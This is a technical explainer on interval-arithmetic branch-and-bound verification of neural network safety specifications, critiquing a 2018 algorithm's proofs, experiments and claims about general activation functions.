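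When M is empty, every input therefore lies in a discarded box. The corresponding output lies in that box's enclosure, which contains no unsafe outputs, so the network is safe. This argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm selects or cuts boxes, and any other way of computing enclosures would work in place of interval arithmetic.

Termination depends on the cutting rule. Suppose the algorithm always cuts the longest side, and consider a box with n sides and width w. After n cuts, every side is at most w/2 long. If some side were still longer, it would never have been cut, so all n cuts would have gone to the other n − 1 sides, and at least one of those would have been cut twice. But after its first cut, that side was at most w/2 long, so the algorithm would have cut the longer, uncut side instead.

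The width therefore halves at least once in every n cuts. If the first box has width w0, no box can be the result of more than

n × ⌈log2(w0/ε)⌉

successive cuts, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. There are only finitely many such boxes, and the algorithm handles each at most once, so it stops. For the unit square and ε = 0.01, the limit is 14 cuts in a row. This still allows for up to 2^14, or 16,384, final boxes.

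With a bad rule, the algorithm may run forever. If it always cut x2 on the small network, the lowest box would still span the full range of x1. Its lower bound would stay at −0.762 and its width at 1, so the algorithm could neither discard it nor give up on it. *Subdivision directions in interval methods* (Csendes and Ratz, 1997) characterises the rules under which interval searches of this kind converge.

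### How small does the tolerance have to be?

A safe network can get the verdict "Uncertain" if the tolerance is too large. The bound on the enclosure's width from the previous section shows how small is small enough. Let γ, the width constant, again be the product of the row-sum norms and slope bounds. Let m be the margin, the smallest distance from any true output to the unsafe region, measured by the largest coordinate difference. The claim is that Algorithm 1 returns "Safe" whenever

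ε < m/γ.

To prove this, consider any doubtful box of width w that the algorithm examines. The box's enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, so it contains some unsafe point u. The box also contains an input from X, and by the width bound, that input's true output is within γw of u. But no true output is closer than m to an unsafe point, so γw ≥ m, and hence w ≥ m/γ. Every doubtful box is therefore wider than ε, so the algorithm never returns "Uncertain". Since it always stops, it must return "Safe".

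For the small network, the margin is 0.25 and γ is 4, so any tolerance below 0.0625 is certain to work. But in the hand calculation, the narrowest box the algorithm had to cut was 0.5 wide, so any tolerance below 0.5 gives "Safe".

The gap can be far larger in deeper networks. Suppose a network has six layers of weights, each with a largest row sum of 5, and activations with slopes of up to 1. Then γ is 5^6, or 15,625. With a margin of 0.1, the theorem requires a tolerance below 0.0000064, although a much coarser one may be enough. The margin is also unknown until the verification is complete, so in practice an engineer has to pick a tolerance and reduce it if the verdict is "Uncertain", as Xiang and colleagues suggest.

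If the verdict is "Uncertain", the algorithm has found a doubtful box no wider than ε, so by the same argument at least one true output lies within γε of the unsafe region. With a tolerance of 0.01, an "Uncertain" verdict for the small network means that it produces an unsafe output or comes within 0.04 of one.

The theorem guarantees nothing when the margin is zero. If only negative outputs are unsafe, the small network is safe, but its outputs reach 0, the border of the unsafe region, along the bottom edge. Every box on that edge has the lower bound tanh(a) − tanh(b), which is negative however narrow the box is, so the algorithm returns "Uncertain" at every tolerance. If the unsafe region includes its boundary and X is closed and bounded, every safe network has a positive margin, so some tolerance is small enough to prove it safe.

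### A verdict of "Unsafe"

Algorithm 1 cannot report that a network is unsafe. If X contains an unsafe input, the box around that input is doubtful at every size, so the algorithm keeps cutting until it reaches the tolerance, then returns "Uncertain". It can return the same result for a safe network with a small margin, so an engineer can't tell the two cases apart.

Unlike Algorithm 1, an older related algorithm can identify unsafe inputs. *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations* (Jaulin and Walter, 1993) describes set inversion via interval analysis (SIVIA), which finds all inputs that a function maps into a target set. Like Algorithm 1, SIVIA discards a box if the enclosure misses the target, but it also accepts a box if the enclosure lies entirely inside the target. It bisects any other box unless the box has reached the tolerance, in which case it stores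 the box as indeterminate and continues with the rest. The accepted boxes lie inside the solution set, and together with the indeterminate boxes they cover it. With the unsafe region as the target, SIVIA would map the unsafe inputs.

Researchers still build on SIVIA. *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance and Explaining Neural Classifier* (2022) uses it to study neural networks' decisions, and *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (2026) uses a paving algorithm of the same type.

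Xiang and colleagues compare their algorithm with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, a method for checking programs and circuits. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrate the method in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. A simplified model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The specification requires the light always to turn red again, but in the simplified model it can stay in "go" forever. The checker reports this endless run as a counterexample. CEGAR then checks whether the run can occur in the original system. It can't, so CEGAR splits the merged state to eliminate it. If the run had been possible there, CEGAR would have reported it to the user.

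Algorithm 1 has the outer part of this loop. It starts from a coarse description that allows more behaviour than the real system, accepts a proof if there is one, and otherwise refines the description. But it never picks a point in the overlap as a possible counterexample and checks whether the network can produce it, so it can't find a real violation or direct a cut at the cause of a false alarm. Clarke and colleagues guarantee that each refinement removes the false counterexample, whereas a bisection can leave the overlap unchanged, as cutting x2 did for the lower quarters in the worked example. "Branch and bound" is a more accurate name for Algorithm 1.

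Later work on neural networks comes closer to CEGAR. The algorithm in *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) alternates between searching for a counterexample and refining its bounds, and uses the results of failed searches to guide the proof. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the network with a smaller one and restores some of the removed neurons when the two networks give different results for an input.

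A simple repair for Algorithm 1 is to run the network at the centre of every doubtful box. If the centre belongs to X and its output is unsafe, the network is unsafe, and the algorithm can return that input as evidence. This adds little computation, because one run of the network takes about half as much as an enclosure. Van Emden and Moa recommend a similar step for Moore–Skelboe, where the function's value at a point inside a box gives a better upper limit on the minimum than the enclosure does.

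Suppose outputs of 1 and above are unsafe for the small network. The centre of the upper left quarter is (0.25, 0.75), where y is 1.224, so the network is unsafe. A search that tests the centre of each box and starts with the left half finds this point after two bisections. SIVIA's test takes four bisections on the same path, because it needs a box whose entire enclosure is at least 1. Without either test, the algorithm would make at least 14 bisections at a tolerance of 0.01 and then return "Uncertain".

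Unsafe inputs are harder to find when they fill less of the input set. If the unsafe region starts at 1.5, the unsafe inputs lie close to the corner (0, 1). Bisecting toward that corner first produces a box with an unsafe centre after ten bisections, when the box is a square of side 1/32.

In general, testing the centres of boxes will find a violation if the unsafe inputs include a small cube. If all inputs within r of an unsafe input, in every coordinate, are also unsafe and belong to X, then once the box around that input is narrower than 2r, its centre is also unsafe. The tolerance must therefore be below 2r. The algorithm must also store small doubtful boxes and continue, as SIVIA does, or a doubtful box elsewhere could end the search first.

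If the unsafe inputs cover too little of the input space, the box centres may all miss them. If an output of exactly 0 counts as unsafe, the small network is unsafe, but only inputs on the bottom edge produce that output, and no box has its centre there. The repaired algorithm therefore returns "Uncertain" at every tolerance. It does the same when only negative outputs count as unsafe, in which case the network is safe.

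### Does the order of the boxes matter?

If the verdict is "Safe", the order in which the algorithm checks boxes doesn't change the number of evaluations. The algorithm must cut every doubtful box and discard every other one, and whether a box is doubtful doesn't depend on when it is checked. The order does affect memory, because always taking the newest box finishes one part of the input set before starting the next, which keeps the list short. Jaulin and Walter use this order and report that the list needs surprisingly little memory even with many variables.

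If the verdict is "Uncertain", the order in which boxes are cut can matter a lot, because the algorithm stops at the first doubtful box that is no wider than ε. In the small network, with all negative outputs unsafe and a tolerance of ε = 0.01, every box on the bottom edge is doubtful and every other box is safe. Always taking the newest box reaches a square of side 1/128 after 14 bisections, or 29 evaluations. Always taking the oldest box means cutting all the larger doubtful boxes first, so reaching the same verdict takes 381 bisections, or 763 evaluations.

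Moore–Skelboe's order would also be slow here. It starts with the box with the lowest bound, and wide boxes tend to have the lowest bounds, so it would delay most of the narrow boxes that could end the search.

Once the algorithm runs the network at box centres, the best order is one that reaches an unsafe input early. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) criticises the usual practice of handling subproblems in order of arrival. Its method starts with those most likely to contain a counterexample. If there is none, only the order has changed, so the method should lose little time. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) also favours promising subproblems and stops at the first counterexample, but adapts the order as the search proceeds.

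### Testing a box against the unsafe region

Line 7 tests whether an output box and the unsafe region share a point. The 2018 paper doesn't explain how to do this, and the right method depends on the region's shape.

The simplest case is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Let an output be unsafe when

c1·y1 + … + cm·ym + d > 0,

where the numbers ci and d come from the specification. The rule for a neuron's weighted sum also gives the largest value of this sum on the box. The box misses the unsafe region exactly when that value is at most 0. For example, suppose the output box is [0.2, 0.9] × [−1, 3] and outputs with y1 − y2 > 2 are unsafe. The largest difference is 0.9 − (−1) = 1.9, so the box is safe. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) uses this form as a general linear specification and checks it with an upper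 bound from interval arithmetic.

A polytope is a region where several such inequalities all hold. If the permitted outputs form a polytope, an output is unsafe if it violates any of the inequalities. The unsafe region is then a union of half-spaces, and the box is safe exactly when it intersects none of them. For the robot arm, the permitted region is a rectangle, with the first coordinate between −14 and 3 and the second between 1 and 17, so the test takes four comparisons.

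The test is harder when the unsafe region is a polytope, because an unsafe output must then satisfy several inequalities at once. A box that misses any one of the half-spaces is safe, but a box can overlap every half-space and still miss the polytope. Suppose the output box is the unit square and an output is unsafe when both y1 + y2 ≥ 1.8 and y1 − y2 ≥ 0.5. The box overlaps both half-spaces, since the corner (1, 1) satisfies the first inequality and the corner (1, 0) satisfies the second. But adding the inequalities gives 2·y1 ≥ 2.3, or y1 ≥ 1.15, which is impossible in the unit square. Linear programming, the standard method for optimising under linear inequalities, can decide such cases exactly.

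Checking the half-spaces one by one is quicker and still sound, because failing to discard a box only leads to another cut. The margin theorem also still holds, but with a different margin m. For each true output, we take the largest of its distances to the individual half-spaces, and m is the smallest of these values over all outputs. If the polytope has a sharp corner, m can be much smaller than the distance to the polytope, so the algorithm may need a smaller tolerance.

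#### When the correct label must score highest

A classifier's output has one score for each label, and the specification usually requires the correct label t to have the highest score. The output is unsafe if any other label j has a score yj ≥ yt. The box test shows that the label can't change if the lower bound for yt is greater than the upper bound for every other score. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) uses the worst case for this test, with the correct score at its lower bound and all the others at their upper bounds.

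This test is exact for the output box, but the box treats the scores as independent, although they depend on the same hidden neurons. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) avoids this form of the dependency problem by merging the comparison into the last linear layer. Write h for the vector of values in the last hidden layer, wt and wj for the weights of the two scores, and bt and bj for their biases. Then

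yt − yj = (wt − wj)·h + (bt − bj).

The label's score minus class j's score is a single linear function of the hidden values, so interval arithmetic can bound it directly. If the lower bound is positive, j cannot outscore the label. For a half-space specification with coefficients c and constant d, the same step replaces c with Wᵀc and d with c·b + d, where W and b are the weights and biases of the last layer and Wᵀ is the transpose of W.

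For example, suppose two hidden values h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 1], the correct label scores 3·h1 + 2·h2 + 0.5, and another label scores 2·h1 + 2·h2. Bounding each score separately gives the intervals [0.5, 5.5] and [0, 4], which overlap, so the test on the output box fails. But the difference between the scores is h1 + 0.5, which is at least 0.5, so the correct label always scores higher.

Merging never makes the bound worse. If a hidden neuron has an interval of width r and weights wt and wj into the two scores, it adds |wt − wj|·r to the width of the merged interval. Computing the scores separately adds (|wt| + |wj|)·r, which is at least as much. But merging only recovers cancellation in the last layer, so the excess width from earlier layers remains.

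The handwriting classifier in the 2018 paper applies a logistic function to each weighted sum in its last layer, so that layer isn't linear. Merging still works because the logistic function is strictly increasing, so the label with the highest weighted sum also has the highest score. The verifier can leave out the final logistic functions and compare the sums. This shortcut would be unsound with ReLU outputs, since two different negative sums would both become 0, giving tied scores.

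## What did the experiments show, and how far do the comparisons reach?

Xiang and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on a network with random weights, the robot arm, and a classifier of handwritten digits. On the first two, they compared it with their own 2017 method, which cuts the input set into equal cells. They conclude that the new algorithm needs about 3 to 7 percent of the older method's computation. But the 2017 method also used looser bounds, so part of the reduction may come from the tighter bounds rather than from using the specification.

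### One radius for a whole layer

The 2017 method starts from test runs. It covers the input set with a uniform grid, runs the network at the centre of each cell, and computes how far the output can move while the input stays in the cell. Xiang and colleagues call this distance the maximum sensitivity of the network at that input. They describe a cell by its radius δ, which is half the length of a side, and go through the network one layer at a time:

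1. For each neuron, find the smallest and largest weighted sum when no incoming value is more than δ away from its value in the test run.
2. Apply the activation function to both sums, and note which result is further from the neuron's value in the test run.
3. Take the largest of these distances in the layer and use it as δ for every neuron in the next layer.

The last layer's radius gives a box with equal sides, centered on the test run's output, that contains all outputs for the cell.

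These boxes are sound but wider than those of interval arithmetic, for two reasons. Step 2 makes each neuron's range symmetric around the test run, even if its value can only move far in one direction. Step 3 gives every neuron in the layer the radius of the most sensitive one. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which includes the method under the name MaxSens, separates the two effects by adding an intermediate version that keeps the ranges symmetric but gives each neuron its own radius.

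The small network, y = tanh(x1 + x2) − tanh(x1 − x2), shows the difference on the upper right quarter of the unit square. The test run at (0.75, 0.75) gives hidden values of 0.905 and 0. The first can move by at most 0.144 and the second by at most 0.462, but both use the shared radius of 0.462, so the output's radius is 0.924.

| Bounds on the quarter | Lower | Upper | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared radius per layer | −0.019 | 1.829 | 1.848 |
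| One radius per neuron | 0.299 | 1.511 | 1.211 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.299 | 1.426 | 1.127 |
| True range | 0.443 | 1.367 | 0.924 |

Most of the extra width here comes from the shared radius. Sharing it lets the program store one number per layer instead of one per neuron, which the survey describes as a small gain.

The test runs give the 2017 method one advantage, which is that it can return "Unsafe" while Algorithm 1 can't. Before computing any bounds, it checks the output at each cell's centre, and it returns "Unsafe" if any of these outputs is unsafe.

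The 2017 method can tighten its bounds only by shrinking every cell at once. Xiang and colleagues timed this on a random network with two inputs, five tanh neurons and two outputs, with the unit square as the input set:

| Radius | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.044 s |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.053 s |
| 0.025 | 400 | 0.086 s |
| 0.0125 | 1,600 | 0.251 s |

On a longer, narrower input set, the same network got the verdict "Uncertain" with 15 cells and "Safe" with 60.

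### The random network

The first 2018 experiment used a network with two inputs, two outputs and five hidden layers of ten neurons each. Both inputs ranged from −5 to 5, and an output was unsafe if both its coordinates were at least 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, Algorithm 1 proved the network safe.

| | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 4,095 | 21.45 s |
| Uniform grid, 2017 method | 111,556 | 294.37 s |

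Algorithm 1 used 3.67 percent as many boxes as the grid and about 7.3 percent as much time. The "3 to 7 percent" in the paper's introduction appears to come from these two ratios. If so, the range combines two measurements of a single run and doesn't show how the saving varies between problems.

The time fell less than the number of boxes, probably because the final count leaves out some of the work. A search that starts with one box and ends with 4,095 computes 8,189 enclosures, because it also bounds every box it later cuts. That is 7.3 percent of 111,556, almost exactly the ratio of the times. On this reading, both methods took about 2.6 milliseconds per enclosure.

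Xiang and colleagues don't state whether their count includes the boxes that the algorithm later cut in two. The pattern in the counts suggests that it does: 4,095 is 2^12 − 1, and the count for the robot arm, 15, is 2^4 − 1. A search that ends with 2,048 boxes computes 4,095 enclosures, and one that ends with 8 computes 15. But if the count includes the cut boxes, each enclosure took twice as long as in the older method, for no obvious reason. The count still more likely includes them, and the time is the better measure of the saving.

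The saving also depends on how fine a grid the older method needed. Since 111,556 is 334², the cells were about 0.03 wide (a radius of 0.015). Xiang and colleagues don't report whether a coarser grid would have failed. If a radius of 0.02 had been enough, the grid would have had 62,500 cells, and Algorithm 1 would have computed 13 percent as many enclosures as the older method, rather than 7 percent.

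The position of the unsafe region also matters, as it did for the small network. The experiment used only one unsafe region, and another might give quite a different ratio for the random network. The paper doesn't give the random weights or the activation function, so readers can't repeat the test from it.

### The robot arm

The robot arm's network has two inputs, five hidden tanh neurons and two linear outputs. In 2017, a grid with radius 0.05 left the specification undecided, and a grid with radius 0.02 proved it using 729 cells. Algorithm 1 proved the same specification in 0.27 seconds using 15 boxes, about 2 percent as many.

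The grid may again have been finer than necessary. A radius of 0.05 corresponds to 11 × 11 cells and a radius of 0.02 to 27 × 27, and Xiang and colleagues report no attempt with a radius in between. A grid of 12 × 12, or 144 cells, might have been enough. In that case the 15 boxes would be about 10 percent of the number of cells.

The paper reports no running time for the older method on this problem, but the 2017 timings allow a rough estimate. That method handled 1,600 cells in 0.251 seconds on a network of the same size, so it could probably have finished all 729 cells of the robot arm in less than the 0.27 seconds that Algorithm 1 took for 15 boxes. The computers may have differed, and most of the 0.27 seconds is probably fixed overhead, since it comes to 18 milliseconds per box, compared with 5 for the much larger random network. The experiment therefore shows a large reduction in the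 number of boxes, but not that the new method was faster. When Xiang and colleagues returned to the robot arm in 2020 with a method that uses test runs to guide the cutting, they again compared it with the uniform grid and reported that it needed about 3 percent of the computation.

### Handwritten digits

The third network labels images of handwritten digits. It has 400 inputs, one for each pixel of a 20 × 20 image, 25 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, with logistic activations in both layers. Xiang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and report an accuracy of about 97.5 percent. The specification required the label to stay the same when every pixel in a small patch at the top left corner changes by up to 0.5 in either direction.

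With a 4 × 4 patch, the network violates this specification. Xiang and colleagues show an image of a 2 that the network labels as a 1 after such a change, but they don't explain how they found it. With a 3 × 3 patch, the algorithm proved "after 512 bisections" that the label of this image can't change. They report the same result for all 5,000 images.

Only nine of the network's 400 inputs vary in the proof, each over a range of length 1. Halving each range once divides the input box into 2^9, or 512, equal boxes. This matches the reported number, which probably counts boxes rather than bisections, since it takes 511 bisections to produce 512 boxes. If the algorithm did halve every pixel's range once, the specification saved no work on this image. A uniform grid with two cells per pixel would have given the same proof with 512 enclosures, whereas the bisection search would have needed 1,023.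 For the 16 pixels of the larger patch, halving each range once would already give 65,536 boxes.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the network keeps its accuracy of 97.5 percent under any change of this kind. That is correct for the 5,000 images, but they trained the network on the same images and mention no separate test set, so the proof doesn't cover new handwriting. If the 97.5 percent figure applies to these images, the network mislabels about 125 of them, and the proof shows only that those wrong labels stay the same.

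The choice of patch narrows the result further. The corner of a digit image is usually blank, so changing it leaves the digit untouched. A network could pass this test and still change its label when a few pixels of a stroke change. But the specification is stricter than necessary if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, because subtracting 0.5 from a blank pixel then gives a negative brightness, which no real image has. The proof for the 3 × 3 patch also covers these impossible images, and the misread 2 may be one of them.

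Xiang and colleagues give no running time for the digit experiment and no comparison with the uniform grid, so the experiment shows that the method can produce a proof for a classifier but not how efficient the method is.

### Guidance or tighter bounds?

Algorithm 1 differs from the 2017 method by giving each neuron its own interval and cutting only doubtful boxes. Measuring how much each change contributes would require testing all four combinations of bounds and cutting. The 2018 paper tested only two, the old bounds with the old grid and the new bounds with the new cutting.

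The small network is simple enough to test all four combinations by hand. As before, outputs of −0.25 or less are unsafe. The shared radius suits square cells, so in this comparison the guided search cuts each doubtful square into four equal squares instead of bisecting it. The table gives the number of enclosures each combination needs, including those for squares that the search later cuts.

| | Uniform grid | Guided cutting |
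|---|---|---|
| One shared radius per layer | 25 | 21 |
| Interval arithmetic | 16 | 13 |

Tighter bounds alone reduce the number from 25 to 16, while guided cutting alone reduces it only to 21. A comparison like the one in the 2018 paper would report a drop from 25 to 13, which a reader might wrongly credit entirely to the specification.

The shares could be very different for the random network. It has six layers of weights, so the shared radius can widen the bounds more times, since each layer passes its largest uncertainty on to every neuron in the next. But guided cutting also helps more when the proof needs a fine partition, because it leaves large parts of the input set in big boxes. The published numbers aren't enough to separate the two effects. Running interval arithmetic on a uniform grid would have separated them, with very little extra programming.

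Later work on a related problem did vary the two parts separately. In *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, Everett, Habibi and How (2020) looked for the tightest enclosure of a network's output set using a fixed amount of computation. On the robot arm, they started from the 2020 method of Xiang and colleagues, which uses interval arithmetic, and allowed each program two seconds. The error fell by 80 percent when the program always split the box whose outputs extended furthest beyond a set of sampled outputs. It fell by 96 percent in total when they also replaced interval arithmetic with CROWN, which bounds each activation between two straight lines.

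Everett and colleagues also tested random networks with two inputs, 100 hidden neurons and two outputs. They allowed up to 100 enclosure computations per network and averaged the error over ten networks. Here the table shows all four combinations, with the 2020 method doing the cutting:

| | No cutting | With cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 77.7 | 4.06 |
| CROWN | 3.29 | 0.0123 |

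In experiments by Everett and colleagues, better bounds alone and cutting alone each reduced the error by a factor of about 20, and together they reduced it by a factor of more than 6,000. On a much deeper network, better bounds without cutting achieved far more than cutting without better bounds. These results show that the bounds can matter as much as the choice of where to cut, so an experiment that changes both at once can't establish which one caused the result. They don't show how Algorithm 1's saving divides between the two, because the experiments measured the tightness of an enclosure and had no unsafe region that would let a search stop early.

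### The missing competitors

All three networks were small even for 2018. They had 52, 7 and 35 neurons, not counting the inputs. Each of the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 had 300 hidden neurons, and the experiments do not show whether Algorithm 1 would have finished on a network of that size.

The experiments also don't show how the method compares with other verifiers. Xiang and colleagues discuss several, including Reluplex, but ran none of them. This is partly excusable because many verifiers of the time accepted only ReLU networks and so couldn't handle the robot arm or the digit classifier. But Algorithm 1 accepts ReLU networks too, so Xiang and colleagues could have run it on the aircraft networks, for which Katz and colleagues had already published specifications and running times.

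The 2019 survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* timed the uniform-grid method, MaxSens, and 15 other verifiers, but not Algorithm 1. All 16 programs proved the specification on a toy network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. MaxSens took 1.98 seconds, two others took 56 and 251 seconds, and the remaining 13 took at most 0.0025 seconds each. The survey used its own simplified implementations, written for readability rather than speed, and fixed overhead may account for much of the difference on such a small network. Still, MaxSens was much slower than most of the verifiers in that test, so running 14 times faster than MaxSens on one random network doesn't establish that Algorithm 1 was competitive with the other verifiers available in 2018.

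## Which activation functions does “general” cover?

One of Algorithm 1's main attractions in 2018 was that it wasn't limited to ReLU networks. Xiang and colleagues present it as a method for general activation functions, whatever their form. The claim rests on two assumptions, and the algorithm as written requires the narrower one.

### A valid enclosure and a simple formula

The first assumption is that the activation function combines finitely many arithmetic operations and "standard functions", which are piecewise monotone functions such as exponentials, logarithms, rational powers, absolute values, sines and cosines. Replacing each step with its interval version then gives a valid enclosure. Almost any formula an engineer would write satisfies this assumption.

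However, the enclosure can be poor. For tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)) with z in [−1, 1], the numerator lies in [−2.35, 2.35] and the denominator in [0.736, 5.44], so the quotient lies in [−3.19, 3.19]. This enclosure is correct but useless, since tanh always lies in [−1, 1]. The variable z appears four times in the formula, so the dependency problem arises inside a single neuron.

The second assumption is that the activation never decreases, so applying φ to the two ends of the interval, as the endpoint formula does, gives the exact range, here [−0.762, 0.762]. Linear functions, ReLU, the logistic function and tanh satisfy both assumptions. So does the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 otherwise.

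The theorem on widths also requires a limit on the activation's slope, which doesn't follow from the other two conditions. For example, the square root is a standard function on non-negative numbers and never decreases, but its slope is infinite at zero. It turns the interval [0, w] into [0, √w], so the input interval must be 100 times narrower to make the output interval ten times narrower. The bounds still converge, but more slowly than the rate in the theorem.

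### Functions with turning points

Two popular activations are not monotone. The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The sigmoid linear unit (SiLU), also called Swish, is z·σ(z), where σ is the logistic function. Both look like a smoothed ReLU with a shallow dip to the left of zero.

The endpoint formula is unsound for such functions. Suppose a network has one input and computes y = GELU(x) for x in [−2, 1], and outputs below −0.1 are unsafe. The formula gives [−0.046, 0.841], so Algorithm 1 would return "Safe". But the input −0.75 gives an output of about −0.17.

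The fix is to evaluate φ at both ends of the interval and at every turning point between them, then take the smallest and largest results. Between neighbouring points, φ only rises or only falls, so its values there lie between its values at those two points. For a continuous activation, the resulting bounds are again exact for a single neuron, because the weighted sum takes every value in its interval.

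This rule requires knowing the turning points. GELU's slope is Φ(z) + z·φ0(z), where φ0 is the normal density. It is zero at z ≈ −0.752, where GELU's value is −0.16997. SiLU's slope is σ(z)·(1 + z·(1 − σ(z))). When this is zero, z·σ(z) = z + 1, so SiLU's minimum value is the turning point plus one. The turning point is z ≈ −1.27846, so the minimum is −0.27846.

On the interval [−2, 1], which contains both minima, the methods compare as follows:

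| | Endpoints only | Endpoints and turning point | Interval product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | [−0.046, 0.841] | [−0.170, 0.841] | [−1.683, 0.841] |
| SiLU | [−0.238, 0.731] | [−0.278, 0.731] | [−1.462, 0.731] |

The last column multiplies the interval for z by the interval for Φ(z) or σ(z), which is what the first assumption alone allows. The resulting bounds are sound, but the lower bound for GELU is about ten times too low. A programmer who stores the minimum as a constant should round it down. For GELU, −0.17 is safe, but −0.278 for SiLU is slightly too high.

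A program that uses the endpoint formula by mistake may pass its tests. Suppose GELU replaces tanh in the small network, giving y = GELU(x1 + x2) − GELU(x1 − x2). The hidden sums on the unit square are still [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. The correct rule gives an upper bound of 2.124, and the unsound endpoint formula gives 2.113. Both exceed the true maximum of 1.954 because interval analysis ordinarily overestimates the range, so no test run would expose the error.

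The width theorem still holds when φ is not monotone. If the slope of φ never exceeds ξ in absolute value, its range on an interval of width w is at most ξw wide. For GELU, ξ is about 1.129 (the slope at z = √2), and for SiLU it is about 1.100. With five hidden layers of GELU neurons, the width constant γ is therefore about 1.83 times what it would be with ReLU and the same weights.

Sine has infinitely many turning points, but the rule is short because its maxima all equal 1 and its minima all equal −1. The upper bound is 1 if the interval contains π/2 plus a whole multiple of 2π, and the lower bound is −1 if it contains −π/2 plus such a multiple. Any bound not set this way is the value of sine at one of the endpoints. On [1, 2], sine equals 0.841 and 0.909 at the endpoints, but the interval contains π/2, so the range is [0.841, 1].

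Sine's slope never exceeds 1, so the convergence guarantee applies. But any interval of width 2π or more gives [−1, 1], which is sine's full range and so adds no information. If an input enters a sine neuron with a weight of 30, the bound can be tighter than this only when the box is narrower than 2π/30, or about 0.21, in that input.

### Operations on several values at once

All these functions act on one number at a time. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, does not:

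yi = e^(xi) / (e^(x1) + … + e^(xn)).

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, calls softmax a global activation function for this reason. The endpoint formula doesn't apply to it directly, but the same idea works. Raising a score raises its own weight and lowers all the other weights, so yi is smallest when xi is at its lower end and every other score is at its upper end, and largest in the reverse case. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on extending findings about a network's internal workings from one input to a whole neighbourhood, uses bounds of this kind and describes them as the tightest obtainable from independent score intervals.

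For two scores that both lie in [0, 1], the rule gives each weight the interval [0.269, 0.731]. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives [0.184, 1.359], although no weight can exceed 1. If the score intervals have width at most w, each weight's interval has width at most w/2.

If softmax is the last layer of a classifier, the verifier can usually skip it, as it can skip a final logistic function, because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

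Multiplication is the other common operation on several values. A gated unit multiplies two values computed from the same inputs, so that one controls how much of the other passes through. For factors in [a, b] and [c, d], the product lies between the smallest and the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. These bounds are exact if the factors vary independently. If both factors are the same number x in [−1, 1], the rule gives [−1, 1] for x², whose true range is [0, 1].

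Products have no overall slope bound, because the effect of changing one factor grows with the size of the other. But the width of the product interval is at most

(largest |x|) × (width of Y) + (largest |y|) × (width of X),

where X and Y are the intervals for the factors x and y. The enclosure of the original input box limits the sizes of both factors, and cutting the box can't increase them. The excess width therefore still shrinks in proportion to the box, with a constant that depends on the input set as well as the weights.

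#### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, combine both operations in their attention layers. An attention head computes three vectors for each position in a text: a query, a key and a value. To score a pair of positions, the head multiplies each entry of one's query by the matching entry of the other's key and adds the products. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

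Interval arithmetic can bound each of these steps. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) describes the four-product rule as a simple fallback for the scores. The bounds become loose in the last step, because giving each weight its own interval drops the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Suppose two positions have values 101 and 103 and both scores lie in [0, 1]. Any weighted average lies between 101 and 103, but multiplying each weight's interval by its value and adding the results gives [54.9, 149.1].

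*Vertex-Softmax* avoids this by finding the exact minimum and maximum of the softmax-weighted average over the score intervals, with the values held fixed. Raising a position's score pulls the average toward that position's value. The average is therefore smallest when every position with a value below it has its highest score and every position with a value above it has its lowest. Sorting the positions by value leaves only about n combinations of scores to check instead of 2^n. In the example, this gives [101.54, 102.46].

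The scores also depend on one another, since they come from the same inputs. Suppose one score is t and the other is t + 0.1, with t in [0, 1]. The first weight is always 0.475, but treating the scores as independent gives the interval [0.250, 0.711]. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* gets tighter bounds by tracking those differences directly. To prove which position receives the most attention, it compares the scores without bounding the softmax.

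According to *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), interval bounds for attention are first-order, meaning their error shrinks in proportion to the size of the input region, as it does for ordinary layers. The paper adds that nobody has established an order of accuracy for the transformer verifiers that use linear relaxation. Those verifiers may still give tighter bounds, since a method can be much more accurate in practice without a proven rate.

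Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by its standard deviation. Interval division requires that the divisor's interval exclude zero. Implementations typically add 0.00001 to the variance, which keeps the divisor above 0.003, but dividing by a number that small can make an interval more than 300 times wider.

### Activations that jump

The unit step function is 0 for negative arguments and 1 otherwise. It never decreases, so the endpoint formula is sound. But it has no slope bound, since any interval around zero, however narrow, gives [0, 1]. Bisection may therefore never determine whether a specification holds, even if the network is safe by a wide margin.

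Consider a network with one input x in [0, 1] and two layers of step neurons. The first layer has a single neuron, h = step(x − 1/3). The second has two, and the output is their difference, step(h − 0.4) − step(h − 0.6). Since h is always 0 or 1, these two neurons always have the same value and the output is always 0. If outputs of 0.5 and above are unsafe, the network is safe with a margin of 0.5.

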